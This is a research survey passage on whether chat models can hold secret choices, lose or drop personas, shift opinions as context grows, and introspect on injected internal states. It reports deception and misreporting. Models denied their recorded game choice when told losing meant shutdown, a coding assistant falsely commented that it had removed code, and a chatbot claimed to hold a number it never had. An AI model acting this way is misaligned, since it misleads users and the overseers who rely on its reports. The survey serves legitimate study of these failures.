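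Another test is harder to interpret. The model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games and GPT-4o mini in all 200. But when the researchers told GPT-4o the object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 158 games, and in 145 when they also supplied the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. So most of the contradictions can't be due to the model's failure to choose an object.

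The other test adapts a magic trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, then copy, move and remove them in a fixed series of steps, setting one aside along the way. Whatever the four numbers are, the last one left equals the one set aside. Without written reasoning, nine of eleven models got a match in less than 6% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, got a match in all 150. R1 could have done this without remembering four numbers. The earlier replies followed a script, so it could invent the numbers at the final question and work through all the steps then. GPT-4.1 often refused to answer because the conversation contained no numbers. Huang and colleagues call this an error, but GPT-4.1 described the conversation accurately.

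### Why a chat model can't host Hangman

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the other player guesses its letters. Suppose the board shows "_ A _ E" and the player guesses M. If the word is "game", the host must fill in the M, and if it is "lake", the host must say there is none. A chat model receives the same text in both cases, so its reply can't depend on which word it was supposed to have chosen. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this argument, proving that a model working only from the visible conversation can't guarantee both that the word stays secret and that its answers follow the word it chose.

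The proof assumes that the word could have been a different one. A model whose weights led it to play every game as if the word were "planet" could answer consistently without storing a word, although anyone who had played before would know the answer. When asked to reveal the word in the study, GPT-OSS-120B named "planet" most often and GPT-OSS-20B named "python" most often.

To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and continued it in several copies. In one copy, the user asked for the word. In the others, the user asked whether the word was a particular candidate, either the one just revealed or another that fitted the board equally well. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, denied the others and had not given the word away earlier. In a similar task, the model played a patient with a secret illness while a medical student asked about symptoms.

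The researchers then gave the models a private working memory, a short block of notes that the software keeps between turns and never shows the user. In one version, the model decided when to update the notes, and in the other, the software ran a separate update step after every reply. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed with the simplest update method, which was to rewrite the notes in full.

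| What the model had | Hangman: GPT-OSS 20B / 120B | Hangman: Qwen3 32B / 235B | Illness: GPT-OSS 20B / 120B | Illness: Qwen3 32B / 235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible conversation only | 2 / 12 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 26 | 12 / 14 |
| Notes, updated when the model chose | 50 / 72 | 12 / 78 | 46 / 50 | 14 / 26 |
| Notes, updated after every reply | 76 / 98 | 92 / 100 | 70 / 96 | 18 / 56 |

Four existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-Mem, passed at most 14% of the Hangman games. They stored what the player had said, such as a guess of the letter H, but no secret word, because the conversation didn't contain one. Notes helped Qwen3 32B little on the illness task, probably because it often gave away the illness during the conversation.

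Without a stored word, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-20B tended to answer no to every candidate, as most models did in the number game. GPT-OSS-120B often answered yes to several different words in copies of the same Hangman game.

### When the model reasons in private

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman on three consumer products. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each claimed to have a word and then answered whether it contained an A. Gemini's displayed reasoning summary shows that it chose "GALAXY" before its first reply. When the user asked about the letter A, its reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and it answered that there was no A. Gemini had therefore chosen a word when it claimed to have one, but did not keep that word for the next turn.

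The user then asked each model to be honest and to admit it if the word was not written in the conversation. GPT-5.1 replied that its earlier claim to be thinking of a word "was role-play, not an actual stored state". Claude and Gemini also admitted they had no stored word. These admissions were accurate, but the user's wording strongly suggested them, and a model could give the same answer from general knowledge of how chatbots work. The admissions are therefore poor evidence that any of the models had inspected its own state.

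A model's private reasoning can hold a secret only if the software sends it back to the model with the next message. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) found that developers' documentation describes both keeping and discarding the reasoning. OpenAI describes conversations in which the software discards it after each turn, but also lets developers keep it. Anthropic's software keeps it by default for newer Claude models but removed it for earlier ones. If the software keeps the reasoning, a model that writes "my word is GALAXY" there can read it again later, but this doesn't help a model that announces a choice without writing one down. When Baldelli and colleagues kept all the reasoning, the four models passed 82–98% of the Hangman games but used about ten times as much text as with the short notes.

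A model can answer untruthfully about its choice even when it has written that choice down. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play Twenty Questions and state their chosen object in a separate field of every reply. At the end of the game, the researchers made a copy of the conversation for each possible object and asked in each copy whether that object was the chosen one. When the models had no incentive to deny their object, none of them ever denied every option. When the instructions said that losing would mean being shut down, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every option in 26.7% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42.0%, while GPT-4o never did. Unlike in ordinary Hangman, these models had already recorded the choice they denied.

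### Could the choice be in the activations?

A model computes far more than it writes. As it processes text, it produces numbers called activations. These include the stored keys and values that Ramesh edited, which the model uses when writing later replies. A model might pick a number while writing "I've thought of one", store it in the activations and retrieve it later. Several readers raised this possibility in response to *There is no one there*, an online post about the number game.

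Activations can carry conclusions that never appear in the text. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), researchers changed one field in a prompt that a model had already processed. Updating the stored data for that field alone barely affected the model's decision, but recomputing the data for everything after it changed the decision completely, because the model had stored its conclusion at those later words.

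However, the text and the weights determine these activations, and only the choice of words is random. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used this fact to test whether a choice existed. He asked Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run of a given model then had the same text and so the same activations, apart from possible rounding differences in the hardware, which meant that no run could contain a choice that another lacked.

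This doesn't rule out a choice that is the same in every run. A model could, for example, derive the same number from the wording of the request on every turn. If these two models had done so and could report the number, their later answers would have settled on one option, but the answers were spread over all ten. When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the context, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so they could report a choice that was in the text.

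*There is no one there* reports similar evidence from an experiment in which a model from Mistral, with the randomness turned off, claimed to have chosen a number from 1 to 100. In one continuation of the conversation, it said the number was above fifty. In another, which began with a different question, it said the number was fifty or below. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved similarly. There is no sign that the models in these games had chosen anything, though this doesn't show that a model could never learn to hold a number in its activations. These games also differ from experiments in which researchers plant a state in a model's activations and ask the model to detect it.

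### Five games of Bulls and Cows

Kocakir and Ugurdag studied how the problem appears to a user by playing Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice. In this game, the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. They played five games in Turkish on 26 November 2026, with ChatGPT as the host. They used a program to track which of the 27,216 possible numbers still fitted all the answers and to choose each guess from among them.

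ChatGPT claimed to have a number in all five games, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns of each. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the program guessed 73685, ChatGPT said that only two digits were in the right place. In four of the five games, ChatGPT named a number when asked for it at the end, and each number contradicted at least four of its own answers. In the fifth, it said that it had forgotten the number, though it had probably never chosen one.

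The contradictions alone don't prove that there was no number, because a host with a number can also make scoring mistakes. Kocakir and Ugurdag did not run games in which they gave ChatGPT the number. Those games would have shown how many mistakes come from scoring. Still, the numbers ChatGPT named at the end fitted so few of its answers that occasional scoring mistakes are an unlikely explanation.

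Perfect consistency wouldn't prove that there was a number either. In simulations, one host had no number but always gave an answer that fit at least one of the remaining numbers. It was indistinguishable from an honest host, and the guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average against both. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark that includes Twenty Questions, fails a model when its answers contradict each other, so this host would pass. Another host without a number always gave the answer that left the most possibilities open. It never contradicted itself, but it made the games 41% longer.

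Kocakir and Ugurdag's remedy, commit-score-reveal, takes the number out of the model's hands. Before the first guess, a server draws a random number and a long random string called a salt, stores both where the model can't read them, and publishes a fingerprint:

fingerprint = SHA256(salt followed by number)

SHA256 is a standard function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. If no salt were added, a player could compute the fingerprints of all 27,216 possible numbers and look for the match. During the game, ordinary code on the server scores each guess, and the model only passes on the result. At the end, the server reveals the number and the salt. The player recomputes the fingerprint to confirm that the number was fixed from the start, and can then check every score against the number.

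Kocakir and Ugurdag have not reported any games played this way. A simpler fix would be to put the number in a hidden message to the model. But the model might then reveal the number or score guesses wrongly, and the player would have no proof that the number had stayed the same. Kocakir and Ugurdag recommend that an assistant with nowhere to keep a secret say so before the first guess and offer to guess the user's number instead.

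## Dropping a persona, and what a long conversation leaves behind

A persona usually comes from text in the context, unlike a secret number that a chatbot claims to have picked, which may not be stored anywhere. A developer or user describes the character, and the model's replies in character are added after the description. If the user then writes "stop being a pirate" and the model agrees, the description and those replies remain in the context.

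There seems to be no published test of what happens after a model agrees to drop a persona. Such a test would have a model play a role for a while, tell it to stop, record its agreement and compare its later behaviour with a clean baseline. The closest experiments study simpler instructions that a user gives and later withdraws. Other studies have looked at roles that fade without anyone asking the model to drop them, and at opinions that shift as a conversation gets longer.

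### Withdrawn instructions that models keep following

*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding assistant to add an extra function to every program and later withdraws the request. The assistant sometimes kept adding the function, and occasionally wrote a comment next to it claiming to have removed it. This is much like claiming to have left a role while still playing it. Zhu counted how often the function reappeared, but not how often a false comment came with it.

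In the main test, the user asked for two, five or eight empty functions and later withdrew one of the requests. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases with two functions, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. A model is unlikely to write an empty function with that name unprompted, so the rate would presumably be close to zero if the user had never requested it. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never wrote the withdrawn function in about 600 cases each.

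The model wrote only one program, at the end of the conversation, so it could not have copied the function from its own earlier answers. The error was also no more common when more turns followed the withdrawal. The error may be closer to the interference that Wang and Sun measured, since the model had to leave out one of several nearly identical items.

A model can correctly state that an instruction no longer applies and still follow it. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to list, before each reply, which formatting rules were in force and which the user had withdrawn. A program then checked both the list and the reply.

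| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Correct lists | Withdrawn rules still followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, no list | – | 11.0% |
| Untrained, told to write a list | 0.3% | 16.2% |
| Trained to write the list and follow the rules | 91.6% | 25.8% |
| Also trained to prefer replies that drop withdrawn rules | 89.3% | 4.2% |

The first round of training made the lists accurate but more than doubled the rate at which the model followed withdrawn rules. The second round lowered that rate to 4.2% and left the lists about as accurate as before. Ordinary replies from the untrained model satisfied each of the counted kinds of rule less than 5% of the time, so the withdrawn rules may account for little or none of the final 4.2%.

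How the user words the withdrawal may matter. When Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model a correct list with the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, it followed 38.0% of the withdrawn rules, compared with 13.0% without the list. In Zhu's experiments, a one-sentence note about the withdrawal lowered the error rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, and a note with a positive replacement lowered it to 4.7%. The models and tasks differed, but both results suggest that telling a model what to do now works better than emphasizing what to stop. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found that models could also go wrong after a user proposed a change and then rejected it.

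A role is harder to check than a formatting rule because it can affect a model's vocabulary, opinions and willingness to help. A model that stops playing a role keeps the ability to play it, because that ability is in the weights. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to train personas such as "impolite" out of six models. One standard method made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to reproduce its earlier impolite answers, but raised its score for forgetting the persona only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Two other methods scored above 70, but only because they left the model barely able to write a sensible answer. The researchers' own method suppressed the personas more reliably, but moderately reduced the models' general abilities.

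### Roles that fade while the instruction stays

Models can also lose a role they are supposed to keep. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. The instruction to stay in character, and not to admit to being an AI, remained in the context throughout. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The same models without a role served as the baseline.

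The replies became less faithful to the character over time, especially when the user asked for ordinary help. Answers to personality questions moved away from the character's traits and toward those of the model without a role. By the end, a program found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the answers given in character from those given without a role. The models also became more likely to refuse harmful requests, as they would have done without a role. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma 3 27B, still under instructions to be Lestat, was asked what kind of drug crack is. It replied that it was "programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant".

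All the conversations fitted within the models' context limits, so the software had not cut off the instruction. The persona also faded in larger models, though less. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the instruction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found drift within eight rounds and proposed a similar explanation.

The models' own replies may contribute too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports that habits of style can spread from earlier replies to later ones. A plain answer about shortbread might therefore make the next answer plainer, while each reply in an interview adds another example of the character's voice. To test this, researchers could replace the plain answers with ones in character and see whether the role lasts longer.

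Nobody asked these models whether they were still in role, and a "yes" would have been hard to interpret because their instructions told them to stay in character even when confronted. Another language model rated the replies on a five-point scale. Its ratings matched a human rater's exactly on 64% of a sample and were within one point on 94%, so the general decline is more trustworthy than small differences between ratings.

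A model can also sound like a character without making the character's choices. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated versions of books and scripts and interviewed the characters to confirm that each persona was still present. They then compared the characters' decisions with those the model made without the persona. In three of four decisions, the model's default choice was one the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character should have been. An interview in character is therefore weak evidence that the role is driving the model's decisions.

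According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), models playing people from earlier eras often retracted those people's false beliefs under pressure, while still speaking in character. Models fine-tuned on a persona defended such beliefs only 14% of the time. A deeper form of character training raised this to 62% in Llama 3.3 70B and 42% in Qwen 3 8B. If a model can keep a character's voice without its beliefs, a model told to leave a role might also drop the voice but keep some of the beliefs, so a test of whether it has left the role would have to measure both.

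### An agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also said it couldn't message the user on Discord, the chat service they were using. When the user pointed this out, the conversation returned to normal.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to the software around the model. The software included the description of Paul in the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) only on the first turn of a session. On later turns it sent the conversation history without the description, which in effect dropped the persona without notice.

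Fraile Navarro tested for the fault in 40 sessions. Before the greeting, each agent handled between 1 and 15 "heartbeats", automated messages that prompt it to check for tasks. In 37 sessions, the agent then treated Paul as someone else, failed to recognise the chat channel, or answered with a code meant for heartbeats. None of these failures occurred in another 20 sessions where the software sent Paul's description every time. More heartbeats didn't make a failure more likely, and the agent failed in all ten sessions with only one heartbeat.

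The conversation could also keep the persona going for a while. When a conversation with a person, full of details about Paul, replaced the heartbeats, the agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. This comparison changed both who was writing and what they wrote about, so it doesn't show which mattered. Putting the description back restored Paul in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it just before the greeting, and in all five where the agent had already lost the persona earlier in the conversation.

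Without the description, the user's original correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro also asked agents that had recovered in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Most said they were Claude, though the exact number depends on how one counts replies that mention both Paul and the underlying model.

| What counts as identifying as Paul | Recovered agents, description missing | Agents with the description |
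| --- | --- | --- |
| The original rule, with a separate category for dual identities | 0 of 18 | 15 of 17 |
| Claiming to be Paul without naming the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 17 |
| Speaking as Paul, whether or not the reply names the model | 1 of 18 | 17 of 17 |

The original rule was unreliable. Of the 17 agents with the description, between 6 and 17 counted as Paul, depending on which of three language models did the coding. The second rule showed no difference, because all 17 also named their underlying model. The three coding models agreed under the last rule, but Fraile Navarro devised it after seeing the disagreement and labels it a secondary analysis.

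The plainest replies are more convincing than any of the totals. Thirteen of the 18 recovered agents identified as Claude and did not accept Paul as themselves, while none of the 17 with the description did. The choice of rule therefore affects the size of the difference more than the evidence that one exists. In another test, the greeting left out Paul's name. None of the ten agents without the description treated Paul as someone else in their responses, and all ten said they were Claude when asked.

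"I'm Claude" was an accurate answer, and in these sessions it revealed a change that ordinary conversation had hidden. The name could have come from the remaining system prompt or from training, so the answer isn't evidence that the model had inspected its own state. Such answers can also be wrong. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers altered the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to push it away from its default assistant character. In one example, the altered model denied being a language model, although the unaltered model had said it was one.

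The study also doesn't show how much of Paul was missing from the recovered agents' behaviour. Fraile Navarro measured identity by what the agents said about themselves, and doesn't report separately measuring whether they kept Paul's manner or preferences. All the tests used one model and one set of agent software. Later versions of the software that had run Paul send the description on every turn by default.

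### Opinions that shift as text accumulates

A model without an assigned role can also express different views at the end of a conversation than at the start. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. They use "belief" to mean these answers and choices, and make no claim about what the model holds internally.

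The discussions used moral dilemmas and requests that some models refuse and others accept. Either two models debated a question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The reading and research conditions used 51 political questions. For reading, the models received up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, and for research, they searched for material themselves. Each cell shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage of tool choices that changed.

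| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
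| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Of the models, GPT-5 changed its stated position most often in discussions, and Grok 4 did so most often after reading. In conversations meant to persuade the models, their stated positions shifted early, while their tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. After reading a text, the models generally moved their stated positions toward its politics.

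Some of these changes may be random, and the main results don't include a comparison in which the researchers just asked the same questions twice. GPT-5's stated political positions shifted 1.7% after research, which suggests they were fairly stable, so chance probably explains little of their 13.5% shift after reading. There is no similar check for the moral questions or for the tool choices, which changed in about 8% to 25% of cases even after research.

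Not every change is a fault. A good argument may give a model reason to revise its answer, and a model can also become more cautious on a safety question. Shifts after reading are more worrying because they did not seem to depend on relevant facts. When Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each question, Grok 4 still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases after reading a selection of conservative texts. They suggest that a text's general slant is enough to shift answers, though their method of finding related sentences could have missed some relevant passages.

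The main experiments measured changes in the models' views but did not ask the models whether their views had changed, so there were no claims to compare with the measurements. Comparing total rates can't show whether a model that changed its answer on an issue also changed its tool choice on that issue. The researchers measured the shifts straight after each activity and did not test how long the shifts lasted or whether telling a model to return to its original view would work. Removing the added text should bring back the original answers, apart from random variation.

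## What models can report about their own states

Fraile Navarro's agents could truthfully state that they were Claude without having detected the loss of a persona. To detect and report a change in its state, a model would need an internal trace of the change that affects what it writes about itself. Introspection, in this sense, is a self-report caused by the internal state it describes. Researchers test for it by planting a state in a model and asking the model about it. Some models occasionally detect planted states but miss most of them. Other tests show that models have little ability to predict their own behavior or identify what influenced their answers.

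### Planting a thought and asking about it

Conversation alone can't show whether a model introspects, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts and the model can imitate them. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by putting a known state into Anthropic's Claude models. The method, concept injection, has four steps:

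1. Record the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread". Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The remainder is a vector that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials.
3. Add the vector at one layer of the network while the model reads the question and replies: new activations = original activations + strength × vector.
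4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported a thought and named the right one. The model also had to report the thought before writing the word itself. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own writing about bread, as any reader could. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. Lindsey chose the layer and strength after trying many, so 20% is closer to a best case than an average.

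Some of the failures look much like a false claim of forgetting. In one case, the injected concept "ocean" influenced a reply that denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Opus 4.1 also did much worse when nobody told it what to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and in 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection showed any sign that it had recognised the injected concept.

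Another experiment tested whether a model's account of an earlier reply can depend on an earlier state. Lindsey replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector representing that word to the activations for the text before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on stored activations from before the reply, which Lindsey had altered.

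### "Don't think about aquariums"

Lindsey's last experiment comes closest to asking a model to put something out of its mind. The user asked the model to write out a given sentence and, while doing so, to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In the comparison, the user told it not to think about aquariums. For each token of the sentence, Lindsey measured how closely the activations *a* matched the direction of the aquariums vector *v*:

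similarity = (a · v) / (|a| × |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. As a baseline, Lindsey used the vectors for unrelated words.

When told to think about aquariums, Opus 4.1 showed a similarity well above the baseline, with peaks on particular tokens. When told not to, the similarity was lower but still slightly above zero. Across 16 random pairs of words and sentences, similarity to the unwanted word often stayed above the baseline, and most of the other Claude models showed the same pattern on average. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. Adding "don't" to a sentence that only mentioned the word, as in "I don't often think about aquariums", made little or no difference, so the models seem to have responded to the request and not just to the negative wording.

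An instruction not to think about aquariums has to mention aquariums. Lindsey suggests that attention carries a trace of earlier words into later text, and that the instruction strengthens or weakens this trace. Here the instruction weakened the trace but didn't remove it. How much remained is uncertain, because measuring it cleanly would require a baseline that applies the aquariums vector to a conversation that never mentioned aquariums.

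In Opus 4.1, the trace faded to the baseline by the final layer, just before the model chooses its next token, so it had almost no effect on the sentence. In the older Claude 3 models, it lasted through the final layer. Lindsey did not ask a follow-up question that the trace might have influenced, and reports no claims by the models that they had kept aquariums out of mind. Lindsey also points out that a model might be able to control such a state without being aware of it.

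### Could something simpler explain the detections?

An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey injected the same vectors before unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. Weaker models may differ. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that a general shift toward yes could explain such detections. An online post, *Introspection or entropy*, proposes subtracting this shift:

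introspection score = change in "yes" on the detection question − change in "yes" on a factual question

How strongly injections appear to bias a model toward answering yes depends on the control question. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected 4% to 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 4% to 32%, with no false alarms. Injections rarely made the models wrongly answer yes to ordinary factual questions. But when the researchers kept the experiment's wording and changed only the subject of the question, Qwen accepted some absurd claims. At one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections at the same layer more often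 than it accepted these claims, so a bias toward yes explains only part of the result.

Even a correct report may not come from the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that injecting a vector for "bread" can directly make a model write about bread. The model might then output "I'm thinking about bread" without having detected anything about its own state. They call this causal bypassing. They thought a model's claim that there had been an injection was better evidence, since a bread vector has nothing to do with injections, but later added that this claim might have the same problem.

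Lederman and Mahowald's results support treating a model's claim to detect an injection differently from its claim about what was injected. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (75%). If it could read the content of the injection, its mistakes should have been related to that content. Stopping the injection before the reply began had little effect on how often Qwen detected it, but for injections in the later layers, it made Qwen much less likely to mention the right concept. The model seems to detect that something is odd and then guess what it was, with the continuing injection pushing it toward the right guess.

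A model might also infer an injection because the conversation seems less probable than it should, an explanation known as probability matching. To test whether odd text alone could prompt such a claim, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok." with an out-of-place word such as "Bread." Neither model claimed an injection when there had been none. They also asked the tested model whether a different model had been injected, which it had no way of sensing. At many layers, an injected model said yes about the other model as often as about itself. At some early layers it said yes more often about itself, which the researchers first took as evidence of direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this interpretation after finding that the prompt about the other model was much longer, and that an equally long prompt about the model itself also lowered detection.

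*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, gives a stronger reply to the claim that injections only push a model toward yes. Suppose there were a single "yes" direction *w*, and a vector *v* triggered a yes whenever

w · v > t, where t is a positive threshold

If injecting a vector v triggered a detection only by pushing the model toward yes, the opposite vector, −v, would push it away from yes and could not trigger one. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B often detected and injected the difference between the two concept vectors in each pair, once in each direction. In 23% of the pairs, both directions triggered a detection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

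The researchers traced the detections to features (patterns of activity in the network) that respond to many kinds of disturbance. These features suppress others that normally produce the answer "No". A model may therefore fail to report an injection partly because it tends to answer "No". When the researchers removed the direction in the network's activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model claimed an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

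### Saying no while the trace remains

In most of these tests, the injection continued while the model answered, but a claim to have forgotten is about something earlier. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the model's answers had to come from the stored keys and values for that exchange.

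When asked the plain question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so its replies gave no sign that it had noticed anything. When the researchers translated the activity of earlier layers into word probabilities, they found a clear signal that faded in the last few layers. After they added the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the final probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

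The effect depended heavily on the model and the wording. The same document lowered accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%. In several conditions, the injection affected answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than it affected answers about the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that information can persist in a model without the model recognising it. But their results show that a model can deny a change to its earlier context while information about that change remains in its activations.

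### Injected pain that models did not report

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found little evidence of introspection. Ferrara injected a vector that earlier work had derived from sentences about pain while a model read a neutral task and wrote an answer. In a new turn, the model had to say whether anything had changed and choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotion, and nothing. The injection altered the answer, which could have given the model a clue, so Ferrara also showed it the same altered answer with no injection. Because the text was identical in both cases, only a difference between the two reports would suggest introspection.

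Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, including a version of Qwen with extra training against denying feelings. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the models never named pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of 120 when given only the altered text. Qwen2.5-32B, with and without the extra training, never named it in 2,880 trials with an injection.

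The state was still present when the models made their reports. A probe could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy at that point. The state also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain vector and 16–29% of those with the sadness vector.

Keeping the injection on while the model answered made little difference at the usual strength, where the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 38% of reports about itself, but also in 38% of trials where it judged the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The models did somewhat better with sadness and fear, which they named more often when reporting on themselves than when judging the passage in 6 of 20 comparisons.

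"Pain" is the researchers' label for the vector, and the experiment doesn't show that the models suffered. In a separate check, the vector made Llama's writing self-critical but never produced words for physical pain, so "pain" may not have been the right label for the models to choose. This can't explain why Qwen2.5-32B, without the extra training, reported no change every time. All three models are small, date from 2024 and are much weaker than Claude Opus 4, so the result may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

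Training can teach a model to make such reports. After Ferrara trained a small set of added weights, models named the state correctly on every new task, but they rarely recognised kinds of state that were not in their training. High scores after training may also reflect causal bypassing, in which a model gives the right answer without relying on the internal state it reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models with ordinary fine-tuning reported internal signals well but failed tests in which researchers intervened on those signals. A training method designed around such interventions reduced the problem.

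### Predicting their own behaviour

A model's statement that a fact will no longer affect its answers is a prediction about its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such predictions with models' actual behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers under pushback in different exam subjects, and asked it to predict the rate for each subject. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

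| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
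| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. A model's predictions about itself also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 and 0.27). These predictions seem to reflect how AI assistants usually behave, and hardly anything about how each model differs. When the models were given the exact questions, their predictions added a little information that other models' behaviour didn't provide, mainly about discrimination and sycophancy.

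Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. In evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject.

Stronger models showed no clear improvement. On four evaluations, the average correlation for predictions from a description was 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for smaller models. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) reported a similar lack of self-knowledge in 21 open models. A model's answers about grammar and likely next words predicted its own word probabilities no better than a closely similar model's answers would have.

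### Explaining what influenced an answer

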